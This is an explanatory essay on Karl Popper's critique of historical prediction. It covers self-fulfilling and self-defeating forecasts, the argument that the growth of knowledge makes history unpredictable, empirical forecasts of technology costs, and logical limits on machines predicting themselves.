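# Predicting society: Popper's critique of historical prediction and forecasts that change what they forecast

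## What was Popper attacking when he attacked historical prediction?

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was a philosopher of science who grew up in Vienna and taught for most of his career at the London School of Economics. He is best known for the idea that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. He also held, from his youth on, that no scientific or other rational method can predict the course of human history.

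This second claim is narrower than it sounds. Popper thought economists could predict shortages and black markets, and that a historian who studied earlier tyrannies might, up to a point, foresee the rise of a new one. He was attacking historicism, his name for a view about what the social sciences are for.

### What historicism means

Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, defines historicism as an approach to the social sciences that assumes their main aim is to predict history, and that they can do this by discovering the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends that underlie historical development. This definition excludes a historian who occasionally guesses about the next decade and an economist who looks for laws to work out what a tax will do.

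The definition puts laws and trends side by side, though Popper thought it a serious mistake to confuse them. A law holds universally, while a trend is a direction of change that lasts only as long as its conditions do. If an eight-year-old of ordinary height kept growing six centimetres a year, the child would be more than three metres tall at forty. According to Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, such forecasts are unreliable because people who extend a trend seldom know all the conditions it depends on, so they cannot say how long it will continue.

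In a lecture reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) described historicism more plainly, as the belief that the story of mankind has a plot and that whoever unravels it holds the key to the future. He split this belief into two doctrines. The first is that social scientists should predict revolutions much as astronomers predict eclipses. The second is that, once they have made their predictions, the job of politics is to ease the "birthpangs" (Marx's word) of what is coming anyway.

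Historians generally use "historicism" to mean understanding each period in its own terms, which has little to do with forecasting. Popper says he deliberately chose an unfamiliar label to avoid quarrels over what "really" belongs to historicism, but critics still complained about his usage.

Popper also admitted that he had built arguments for historicism that, as far as he knew, no historicist had ever put forward, in order to give himself a position worth attacking. That may seem unfair to his opponents, but some people did hold the view. Jordan found that the definition fits Marxists such as the Polish philosopher Adam Schaff, who treated historical prediction as part of science. The American Marxist George Novack began his reply to Popper, in *Positivism And Marxism In Sociology*, by asking whether history has regularities that people can know scientifically and use to foresee and shape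 the future. Marxism, he wrote, "says yes". So at least one opponent accepted the central point of Popper's description and defended it. It is much less clear whether the same view was held by everyone on Popper's list, which includes Hesiod, Heraclitus, Plato, Hegel, Comte, Mill and Marx, with the Jewish idea of a chosen people as another early case.

### Why Marx, and why it mattered

Popper's main target was Marx. He told his audience that he would speak as if Marxism were his only object, so that no one could accuse him of attacking it under another name. He also had a tactical reason, which was that many of his fellow rationalists were Marxists, including a number of good British physicists and biologists. He thought that Marxism's claim to use the predictive methods of natural science was a large part of what drew them. He argued that if that claim failed, Marxism lost its standing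 as a science.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper became involved in left-wing politics in 1919 and was for a time a Marxist, but soon gave Marxism up. That year police in Vienna shot dead several young workers at a demonstration that communists had encouraged. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper wrote that he was troubled by having claimed a kind of knowledge that made it a duty to risk other people's lives "for an uncritically accepted dogma". *Popper Falsifies Marx* (1984), an essay hostile to him, quotes the passage and presents his anti-communism as a gut reaction that came long before his interest in scientific method. Popper did not dispute that order of events. He wrote that criticism of Marxism had helped to start him, in 1919, on the way to his first book on the logic of science. His motive has no bearing on whether his arguments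 are valid, but it helps to explain why he gave so much attention to Marx when his case, if sound, would apply equally to Comte.

The next two decades gave Popper a second reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many Austrian Marxists regarded fascism as a necessary step towards the collapse of capitalism and the victory of communism, and in effect welcomed it. The historicist doctrine of politics leads to this view because, if socialism is bound to come and fascism is a stage on the way, resisting fascism only delays socialism. Popper was teaching in New Zealand when Germany annexed Austria in 1938, and the annexation led him to write about politics.

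Popper saw the problem on the right as well as the left. He dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to the victims of "the fascist and communist belief in Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". In his review of the book, *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1959) took the dedication as a guide to the book's concern. On Popper's account, he wrote, theories of inexorable and predictable historical laws seemed to tend toward violence. In a late lecture published by The Great Ideas (2022), Popper said that events had discredited the nationalist interpretation of history, and that this may have helped make the Marxist one so fashionable after Hitler.

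Popper liked a good deal in Marx. He shared Marx's wish to reduce misery and violence, and he agreed that philosophers should help to change the world. He also credited Marx with being among the first to see how much the unintended consequences of people's actions matter to social science. Popper thought that the proper work of social science was to trace these consequences, and that this required no prophecy. For example, a man who urgently wants to buy a house in a certain district does not want to raise prices there, but his entering the market tends to raise them.

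### The texts in order

Popper made his arguments about prediction in different decades. By his own account, the basic thesis dates from the winter of 1919–20, and he had its main outline by 1935. In January or February 1936 he read a paper called "The Poverty of Historicism" to a private gathering at his friend Alfred Braunthal's house in Brussels. The title plays on Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy*, which was a reply to Proudhon's *The Philosophy of Poverty*. Popper then read a similar paper to the economist Friedrich Hayek's seminar at the London School of Economics.

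After a philosophy journal rejected the manuscript, the economics journal *Economica* printed it in three parts in 1944 and 1945. *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, a much longer work that follows historicist ideas from Heraclitus and Plato to Hegel and Marx, also came out in 1945. In 1948 Popper gave the lecture "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences" to an international congress of philosophers in Amsterdam. He argued that long-term prophecy works only for isolated, stationary and recurrent systems, such as the solar system, and that modern society is not such a system.

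The book version of *The Poverty of Historicism* appeared in English in 1957 with a new preface. In it Popper conceded that the original study had shown historicism to be a poor, fruitless method but had not refuted it. He had since found a refutation. He published a first version in 1950, in a paper on indeterminism in physics, but became dissatisfied with it, and in the preface he summarised the argument in five steps. The book therefore opens with its latest argument, followed by a text that Popper had planned some twenty years earlier without it.

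### Conditional prediction and prophecy

The 1948 lecture's central distinction, which Popper used throughout his critique, is between conditional predictions and prophecies. A conditional prediction has the form "if X happens, Y will happen". For example, if you heat the water in a kettle enough, it will boil. If goods are short, the state controls prices and nobody effectively punishes offenders, a black market will develop. Popper used "prophecy" to mean an unconditional prediction, which has the form "Y will happen".

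Prophecies are not all bad. A doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can say outright that the patient will develop a certain rash. The reasoning runs:

1. If a patient has scarlet fever, a rash of this kind will follow.
2. This patient has scarlet fever.
3. So this patient will develop the rash.

The first line is a conditional prediction from medical science and the second is a statement of fact. Together they entail the third, which has no "if" in it. Someone who predicted the rash because of a dream might turn out to be right, but would have no good grounds for the prediction. Popper complained that historicists' prophecies resemble the dreamer's prediction more than the doctor's. Historicists do not derive "capitalism will fall" from tested conditional predictions and known facts, and he maintained that over long periods they could not, because the conditions keep changing in unprecedented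 ways.

Popper's case against historicism is separate from his charge that Marxists protected their theory from failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought that Marxism had begun as a genuinely predictive theory, and that its followers added excuses when the predictions failed. That charge is about how certain people treated certain forecasts, whereas his case against historicism would apply even to a Marxist who accepted every refutation.

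### Private and public predictions

Predictions can also be private or public. A forecaster keeps a private prediction from the people it concerns and announces a public one to them. Suppose a traffic engineer works out on Friday morning that a bridge will jam at five o'clock. If she tells only a colleague in another city, the jam will arrive much as she calculated. If she tells the local radio station, some drivers will leave early and others will take the tunnel, and the bridge may be clear.

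Her broadcast was a self-defeating prediction, since announcing it made the predicted event less likely. A self-fulfilling prediction makes the event more likely. For example, a newspaper reports that petrol will run out next week, and drivers empty the pumps by filling their tanks at once, although the usual deliveries would have been enough. Philosophers call both kinds reflexive predictions, because announcing them affects whether they come true. Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event, in either direction, the Oedipus effect, after the legend in which a prophecy sets off the events that fulfil it.

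These terms describe how the announcement changes the chances of the event, not whether the forecast turns out true. The warning about the bridge was self-defeating if it reduced traffic, even if the bridge still jammed. A report of a petrol shortage may come true because the refinery had closed rather than because of the report. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had heard the forecast, which is often hard to find out.

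A prediction can be both conditional and public. Suppose an economist announces that price controls will produce a black market if goods stay scarce and enforcement stays weak. The alarmed government lifts the controls, and no black market appears. The economist was not wrong, because her prediction applied only if the controls stayed in place. An unconditional prophecy of a black market would have been false. But reactions can also affect whether a conditional prediction holds. If the announcement gives traders the idea of dealing illegally, it makes price controls more likely to produce a black market.

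### Two separate arguments

With these terms in place one can separate two arguments that people often run together under Popper's name.

The first argument is about knowledge that nobody has yet. What people know strongly influences what they do, and nobody can foresee by scientific means what people will come to know. So nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on future knowledge. Someone in 1900 forecasting relations between the great powers in 1950 would have needed to know about nuclear fission, which wasn't discovered until 1938. The second argument is about knowledge that the forecaster has and shares. People who hear a forecast may act on it, and the forecast then describes a situation that no longer exists.

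Unforeseen discoveries can upset a forecast, and so can people's reactions to it, but either problem can arise without the other. No one could react to a forecast made in 1900 and kept secret, but its author would still have known nothing of nuclear fission. In a society where science and technology had stopped for good, new discoveries would no longer upset forecasts, but a report of a petrol shortage could still lead drivers to buy up all the petrol. Secrecy would deal only with the problem of people's reactions. People merge the two problems because a published forecast itself adds to what its readers know.

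The 1957 refutation rests on the first argument. It concludes that "for strictly logical reasons" we cannot predict the future course of human history, as quoted in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*. None of its five steps depends on anyone publishing a forecast or reacting to one. Popper said the argument still allows social prediction in general, including testing economic theories by predicting what will happen under given conditions. It rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them.

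The second argument is harder to attribute to Popper because of where it appears in *The Poverty of Historicism*. The first two of the book's four parts expound historicist doctrines, and the last two criticise them. Part I covers the doctrines Popper called anti-naturalistic, which hold that the methods of physics do not suit the study of society. It discusses the Oedipus effect in a short section on the inexactitude of social prediction. Popper speaks for himself when he proposes the name and accepts that predictions can influence events. But he attributes to the historicists the conclusions that this influence makes exact and detailed social forecasts impossible and threatens the objectivity of social science. Anyone who quotes those lines as Popper's own proof that society is unpredictable is quoting a position he was setting out for later criticism.

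In *Unended Quest*, Popper recalled that he had thought for a time that the Oedipus effect distinguished social science from natural science. He dropped the idea because in biology, too, expectations often help to bring about what is expected. In the later parts of the book he defended the view that the natural and social sciences share one basic method. *Popper and the Oedipus effect*, a paper from São Paulo State University in Brazil, argues that this view conflicts with his admission of the effect, and that he failed to remove the inconsistency. The objection is serious if reactions to forecasts require a different method of testing theories about society. If they only make the ordinary method harder to apply, Popper could admit the effect and still hold that the sciences share one method.

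## Does the growth of knowledge make history unpredictable?

Popper set out his argument from future knowledge in the 1957 preface, in five short steps. Paraphrased, they are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can tell us how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a social science that would predict historical development as theoretical physics predicts the motions of bodies.
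5. So the basic aim of historicist methods is misconceived, and historicism collapses.

The first two steps are premises, and the rest are inferred from them. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the inference with the English economist Thomas Malthus, who reasoned that a growing population with limited resources must soon face mass starvation. Malthus used the best science of his day but could not account for later discoveries about farming and birth control, and the starvation he expected did not come.

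Popper limited the argument to developments that new knowledge may influence, so step three is a much weaker claim than its wording suggests. Steps four and five follow only if nearly everything that historicists want to predict depends on new knowledge. How much of history depends on it is a question of fact that can't be settled by the five steps alone.

### Why nobody can predict the wheel

Popper called step two the decisive one. He reasoned that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", as quoted in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, an essay by an admirer. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface, illustrates this with the internet. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of the internet and how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957.

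Popper did not consider this short argument a proof. He said he had a formal proof, about whether a predictor can predict its own future results, and he published it in *The Open Universe* in 1982.

In *After Virtue* (3rd edition), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre treats new concepts as one of four permanent sources of unpredictability in human affairs. He illustrates this with an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first speaker struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

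To predict an invention in full, you have to say what it is. If the invention is mainly a new idea, saying what it is amounts to inventing it, so a full prediction can't come before the invention.

This works best where the idea is the whole achievement, as with a theorem or a theory in physics, and less well for machines. In the 1950s, physicists could describe a fusion power station but did not know how to build one, because many engineering problems were unsolved. Step two applies to the solutions to those problems, but not to the forecast that people would try to build fusion power stations, which anyone could have made.

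Only radically new concepts are unpredictable in MacIntyre's sense. He has two replies to the obvious objection that people do predict inventions, such as human flight in the myth of Icarus, or flying machines and submarines in Jules Verne's novels. The first is that these were guesses, whereas his argument concerns predictions with rational grounds. The second is that a flying machine is not a radically new idea, since anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two.

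The restriction protects the argument from the Icarus example, but it also excludes aeroplanes, which changed warfare and trade, because by MacIntyre's test the concept of an aeroplane was open to prediction. Mises Wire gives television as another case, which some people foresaw at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set. A stricter definition of "radically new" makes step two easier to defend, but step two then covers less of history.

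MacIntyre adds an argument from mathematics. He considers a computer program that uses the present state of mathematics and the talents of living mathematicians to name some of the unproved statements they will prove within ten years. He argues that the program would need a mechanical way of separating provable statements from the rest, and that Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. Church's theorem does rule out a complete forecast that sorts every statement correctly, but MacIntyre's program only has to name some that will be proved. It could do that by finding a few proofs itself, or by estimating the odds that well-known conjectures will be proved. So the theorem does not show that the future of mathematics is unpredictable.

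MacIntyre was also more cautious about what he had shown than Popper, who claimed "strictly logical reasons" for his conclusion. Critics could object that if nobody can foresee new ideas, nobody can rule out a future theory that predicts them. MacIntyre answered that he had no proof against this but could not make sense of the suggestion.

### Whose knowledge is it?

McDonough traces step two to Popper's indeterminism, his view that the present state of the world does not determine its future. Popper contrasted clocks, which run regularly, with clouds, which are irregular and hard to predict. He thought the world was more like a cloud than scientists had supposed.

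The wheel argument holds even if human thought is deterministic. If the Stone Age speaker's brain were fully deterministic, he still couldn't predict the wheel in full without describing it, and by describing it he would invent it. MacIntyre imagines computers that exchange information, compete and make decisions. An engineer could explain every movement in their circuits, but the computers would be no better than people at predicting their own radically new concepts.

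A visitor who already knew about wheels could watch the tribe roll logs under heavy stones and predict that someone would soon think of an axle. The wheel argument doesn't rule this out, because she already has the knowledge the tribe lacks. Similarly, after 1945, American physicists could predict that Soviet physicists would build an atomic bomb, because the Americans knew it was possible.

So step two limits what people can predict about knowledge that nobody has yet. But much of history is the spread of existing knowledge, such as literacy, vaccination or electric light, between countries. Forecasts of how such knowledge will spread can go wrong in many ways, but the argument about the wheel gives no reason to think they are impossible.

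McDonough points out that step one of Popper's argument refers to human knowledge, but step two refers only to scientific knowledge. Taken literally, the argument omits much of the knowledge that shapes history, which is practical, religious or commercial. This gap is easy to close, because the reasoning also applies to discoveries that were not scientific, such as the wheel. MacIntyre extends it to the invention of tragedy in Athens and to Luther's doctrine of justification by faith alone.

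McDonough also relies on the wording of step two, that no *rational or scientific method* can predict the growth of knowledge. He argues that Popper's argument therefore refutes Marx, who claimed to have a science of history, but not Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*, who relied on an intuitive feeling for the destiny of cultures. He is right, but this is a weak defence of Spengler, who escapes the argument by giving up the claim to scientific grounds. That leaves Spengler in the same position as the person who predicts a scarlet-fever rash because of a dream.

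### Content, dates and odds

Predicting a discovery can mean predicting what people will discover, when they will discover it, how likely the discovery is, or what it will do to society. The wheel argument applies only to predicting what people will discover.

A drug company with a hundred compounds in early trials does not yet know which of them work, though it will later. If about one in ten similar compounds has reached patients in the past, the company can expect about ten successes and plan its factories accordingly. It can thus predict something about the growth of its own knowledge without knowing in advance which compounds work.

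The effects of a discovery can be predicted in the same way. An economist can estimate how many more electric cars people would buy if batteries cost half as much, without knowing what chemistry would halve the cost. This is a conditional prediction, which Popper's own limit allows.

How far this goes depends on the type of discovery. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995), an article on Popper's politics and his case against historicism, cites a defence of social prediction by Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger that emphasises the type of future knowledge involved. The drug company can base its odds on a long record of similar compounds. Someone in 1900 who wanted odds on nuclear fission had no such record and could not have stated the question. They could have put odds on "some important new source of energy by 1950", but such a vague forecast would not have led them to expect a weapon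 that could destroy a city.

Popper's argument does not rule out assigning probabilities to future discoveries. A forecaster can use evidence from earlier discoveries to estimate the odds of similar ones. For a radically new idea, the forecaster can only give odds on a broad category that the idea might turn out to belong to, and the idea's effects will depend on details that the category leaves out.

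In the dispute over longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, the researcher Max Daniel made a similar point against Popper. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* summarizes his argument: Popper's proof may hold for a technical sense of "predict" but not for the everyday sense that matters in decisions. This criticism of step two is right, because people often act on odds, but it does not show that anyone has reliable odds for a particular distant event.

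### How much of this is logic?

*Mises Wire* objects that step two is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later and do not have now, then nobody has it now, but that definition doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge. Similarly, a professor might tell students that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers they don't know. The professor's reason is true by definition, but a student may still know every answer on the exam.

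The objection succeeds against Popper's claim to have refuted historicism by logic alone, because his argument also needs the factual premise that people will go on learning things that matter. *Mises Wire* accepts this premise, and denying it would be odd. Popper partly concedes that he needs it, since his short reason for step two begins with "if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge".

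This premise creates a new difficulty because Popper's conclusion is about the future, so he needs to say that knowledge *will* keep growing and *will* keep shaping events. The main evidence is that it has done so for a long time. But expecting a long-running direction of change to continue is close to what Popper criticised historicists for. So even someone who defends the five steps against most of their critics can find a weak form of historicism in them.

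Popper's best reply is to assume only that nobody can rule out the growth of knowledge, rather than forecast that it will happen. Any forecast that depends on existing technology then carries a risk that the forecaster can't fully describe. This version of the argument contains no historicism, but it shows only that forecasts of history are insecure. To show that they are impossible, or even that they usually fail, Popper would have to use the historical record to estimate how often important new knowledge arrives and how much effect it has.

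### From "strongly influenced" to "cannot predict"

Step three does not follow as it stands, even if both premises are true. An unpredictable factor can strongly influence an outcome without making that outcome unpredictable in every respect. For example, nobody can foresee individual accidents, which strongly influence how long each person lives. Life insurers can still forecast deaths among a million customers quite well, because the accidents average out.

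Some forecasts also hold no matter what anyone discovers. The number of people worldwide who turn sixty in 2060 cannot exceed the number born in 2000. A new medicine could bring the number closer to that limit and a new weapon could push it far below, but no invention can change how many people were born in 2000.

*Mises Wire* uses this gap to defend the Marxist. Popper's argument may show that we can't know *all* the important developments to come, but we might still know some, and the fall of capitalism might be one of them. The article mentions an obvious Popperian reply but doesn't state it. Presumably it is that capitalism might survive because of something nobody has discovered yet. To know that capitalism is doomed, the Marxist would have to know that no such discovery is coming, and that requires knowing something about future knowledge.

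This reply works against Marx, but not against every forecast. We can set a ceiling on the future number of sixty-year-olds without knowing what will be discovered, because no discovery could raise it. But Marx derived the fall of capitalism from what would happen to wages, profits and machinery, and new knowledge changes all of these. So Popper's argument is most effective against long-term forecasts about economies and technology, which were the ones he most wanted to attack.

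McDonough goes further and counts Marx's own books as new knowledge that Marx failed to allow for, since capitalists could read them and change how they acted. But people reacting to a forecast is a separate problem from the growth of knowledge.

Marcuse, in his 1959 review in Partisan Review, objects to the same inference for a different reason. He agrees that knowledge has strongly influenced history, but says that history has also shaped knowledge. In his view, scientific knowledge changes events only once a society accepts it, and societies accept what fits their needs and capabilities. These needs and capabilities can be observed as tendencies, and Marcuse holds that historical prediction never does more than project such tendencies.

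He has a point about timing, since Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven device in the first century and no industrial revolution followed. Someone who knew what a society needed and could afford might predict fairly well which of several known techniques it would adopt.

But a society can only use what somebody has discovered. European governments had wanted more powerful weapons for centuries, but whether a uranium nucleus would split and release neutrons that split others depended on the properties of uranium, which nobody could have learned by studying what governments needed. Discoveries also change what societies need and can do, so new knowledge can change the tendencies that Marcuse wanted to project. Popper says in the preface that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material developments must accept that the growth of knowledge influences history.

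G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's theory of history in a 1978 book, offers a more promising approach. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* reports that he held that the theory describes what happens in normal conditions. In his view, it claims that societies normally tend to develop their productive forces (roughly, the tools, skills and knowledge people use in production). A meteor that destroyed all human society would not refute that claim.

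A Marxist could not treat new knowledge as an outside event, like a meteor, because discoveries are one of the ordinary ways in which productive forces develop. But the wheel argument does not apply to the claim that productive power will grow, because that claim does not name any particular invention. The next part of the theory, about what this growth will do to capitalism, is harder to defend because the effects depend on which inventions people make. A technology that works best in huge factories and one that lets people work alone at home could raise output equally but have quite different effects on class relations.

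If a field must make predictions to count as a science, the limits on prediction matter beyond Marxism. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, shares the logical positivists' demand that additions to scientific knowledge must pass predictive tests. By that standard, if innovation limits what social scientists can predict, it also limits what they can add to scientific knowledge. Popper can reply that conditional predictions are enough for testing. An economist who wants to know what rent controls do to the supply of flats needs conditions to stay roughly stable for a few years, but doesn't need to foresee the next century's inventions. This reply works for theories with short-run consequences. Theories about how societies develop over centuries can be tested far less often, and new knowledge is likely to disturb each test.

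### Forecasting the pace of invention

MacIntyre listed statistical regularities among the predictable parts of social life. He also thought historians could often explain why discoveries were frequent in some periods and rare in others. So people might be able to forecast how fast technology will improve without knowing what the improvements will be.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested this on the costs of technologies. Farmer and Lafond noted that forecasting innovation might seem an oxymoron, since people usually think of innovation as new and unanticipated. They collected yearly cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

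Their starting point was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In its general form it says that the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond added chance:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is its average yearly change (negative if the technology is getting cheaper), and n(t) is a random shock. Each year starts from the previous year's cost, so the effect of a shock is not automatically reversed later. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

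The forecasting rule is to work out the average yearly change over the last few years and assume that it will continue. It uses no information about engineering, research budgets or ideas.

Farmer and Lafond tested how well the method would have worked in the past. For each technology and each possible year, they used the five most recent yearly changes to forecast the following years, then compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to twenty years ahead.

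The model also says how large the errors should be. If K is the typical size of a technology's yearly shocks, as estimated from its recent past, and the forecaster uses m yearly changes to look τ years ahead, the average squared error, in units of K², should be

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term inside the bracket comes from shocks accumulating. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average rate, which adds more error the further ahead one forecasts. With five yearly changes, the formula gives 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead, 20 for five years, 60 for ten and 200 for twenty.

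The real errors grew with the horizon in about this way, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large. This seems to be because shocks come in runs, so a good year tends to follow a good year. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra number, chosen to fit the errors, the model matched the record well at nearly all horizons. Beyond about eleven years there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast, though they had much less data for such long forecasts.

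They then applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Their formula and reported figures for solar give roughly these forecasts, in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Middle forecast, per watt | Range with about a 95% chance of containing the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
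| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

By 2030 the top of the range is about sixty times the bottom, so the forecast is much less precise than an astronomer's, but it is still informative. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, without predicting any of the discoveries that would make modules cheaper.

If step two means that nobody can predict anything about the growth of knowledge, these results are strong evidence against it. They don't refute the narrower claim that nobody can predict the content of a radically new idea. Popper could also say that falling costs are trends, which can stop. Farmer and Lafond agree that trends sometimes break, and their data contain clear breaks. They answer that the measured errors already include the effects of these breaks, which were not large or common enough to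 make forecasting useless.

The selection of technologies is a more serious worry. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by using the complete records, which someone in the past would not have had. They dropped thirteen technologies, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They report that their basic results did not depend much on which data they included. But a technology that never reached the market leaves no series of prices, so the sample favoured successes even before they dropped any.

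In the 1950s, a forecaster could not have extended past price trends to predict how the costs of nuclear and solar power would diverge. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. By 2013, a watt of solar capacity had become about 2,330 times cheaper, adjusted for inflation, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. For several decades, experts forecast American nuclear costs at about a third of what they turned out to be. A forecaster could have extended each trend after some years of price records, but in 1956 there were hardly any, and there are none for a technology that nobody has thought of yet.

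## Can a predictor foresee itself, or someone who hears the forecast?

Popper claimed to have a formal proof that no predictor can foresee its own future results, and he used it to support the second of his five steps. The proof is part of an older dispute about whether anyone could predict a world that runs on strict laws.

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could carry out any calculation. He wrote that for such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers call this intellect Laplace's demon. A universe is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. If our universe is deterministic, its present state and laws already fix next century's wars and discoveries, and it may seem that only ignorance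 stops us from foreseeing them.

### Determined is not the same as predictable

Determinism is a claim about how earlier and later states of the world are related. It leaves open whether anyone could work out the later ones. *Strong Determinism* (2022) uses the example of predicting an election. Deterministic laws alone yield only conditional predictions: if the universe is in exactly this state now, it will be in that state later. To predict the winner, you would also need to know the exact state of the universe at some moment.

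Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish two kinds of predictability. A universe has external predictability if an observer outside it, who knows its laws and initial state, could predict everything in it. It has embedded predictability if a person or computer inside it could do so. They accept that determinism implies external predictability but deny that it implies embedded predictability, even for a predictor with perfect data and unlimited computing power.

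Popper made a similar distinction. In *The Open Universe* he attacked "scientific" determinism, the view that a predictor inside the world could calculate any event in advance as precisely as anyone liked. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes this predictor as a physical part of the system it predicts, which knows all the laws and can do all the relevant mathematics. According to the London Review of Books' review of *The Open Universe*, Popper thought one could believe that every event has a cause and still reject Laplace's conclusion. One of his reasons was that nobody knows the present with absolute precision, so a predictor must first work out how precisely it needs to know the present to predict the future with a given accuracy. Self-prediction raises a different difficulty, which remains even if the predictor's measurements are perfect.

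### The machine that predicts itself

Popper made his argument about self-prediction in his 1950 paper on indeterminism, which grew out of a talk he gave in November 1948, according to the Online Archive of California. He reworked the argument for *The Open Universe*. He credited Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop.

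Suppose a calculating machine knows the laws of nature, makes no mistakes and has a full description of its own state at nine o'clock. Somebody asks it for its complete state at ten. In outline, the argument runs:

1. The machine's state at ten depends on everything it does between nine and ten.
2. During that hour it is working on this prediction, so a complete prediction must cover the steps of its own calculation.
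3. Working out and recording any one of those steps is a further step, which the prediction must cover as well.
4. So the record never gets ahead of the machine. The machine can complete it at ten at the earliest, and by then it is no longer a prediction.

The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has the same trouble with his autobiography, because he needs a year to write up the first day of his life. In the 1957 preface, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper applied the result to every scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine".

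The weak point is step three, which assumes that the machine has to work through its future one step at a time, when sometimes there is a shortcut. For example, a machine that adds one to a counter every second can use a single sum to work out what the counter will show at ten. Some short programs also print their own complete text, so a full self-description is sometimes possible.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, credits the point to Popper and gives a different argument for it. Suppose the machine predicts itself at twice the speed of events, so that after 30 seconds it has a description of its state at 60 seconds. At 60 seconds it will hold a prediction of its state at 120 seconds. The description it made at 30 seconds must therefore include that prediction, which must include the prediction for 240 seconds, and so on without end. Syrakos concludes that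 self-prediction is impossible unless the machine is idle, because a finite memory cannot hold an endless future. But in a deterministic machine the present state and the laws imply every later state, so a finite memory can imply an endless future. Most machines still lack a way to work out that future faster than it happens.

The narrower claim that no machine can foresee everything about itself is safer. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) demonstrates this briefly with a machine that is asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no". If it displays "no", it is wrong because it has denied that its answer would be "no". But if the same machine is asked what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct.

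Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved limits of this kind for all physical devices that observe, predict or remember. They hold whatever the laws of physics are, and he takes them to show that Laplace was wrong even about a classical universe without chaos. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives an example in which Laplace has to answer a question about the universe at noon. Roughly, the example starts with every state the universe could be in when Laplace answers "yes", and uses the laws to follow each one forward to noon. Laplace is then asked whether the universe will be outside this set of noon states. If he answers "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if he answers "no", it will be outside, at least under laws like Newton's, which never lead two different states to the same later one. Under such laws, both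 answers are wrong, however much computing power he has.

These proofs use a question built from the predictor's own reply, and nobody needs the answer to it. They completely refute Laplace's claim that "nothing would be uncertain", but they do not show that a predictor must wrongly answer an ordinary question, such as who will win an election.

Popper's 1950 paper also based an argument on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel. As Rummens and Cuypers reconstruct it, a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to settle a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. They reply that an engineer could build a computer that answers every mathematical question with an error message, and that this computer could predict that it would do so. They find none of Popper's 1950 arguments fully convincing and note that he seems to have had doubts himself.

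### From one machine to a society

In the 1957 preface, Popper extended his result to groups. He reasoned that the proof covers predictors of any complexity, including "societies" of interacting predictors, and that no society can therefore scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

The extension to a whole society holds as well as the original argument does, if the claim is that a society cannot predict all of its future knowledge. A country's scientists, libraries and computers together form one large machine, which has the same difficulty as a small one. Dividing the work does not remove the difficulty. If institute A tries to predict everything institute B will find, and B tries to predict everything A will find, then A's findings include its forecasts of B, which have to cover B's forecasts of A. Each institute therefore has to predict itself by way of the other. In a related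 theorem, Wolpert defines an especially powerful class of predictors, which he calls strong inference devices, and shows that no universe can contain more than one.

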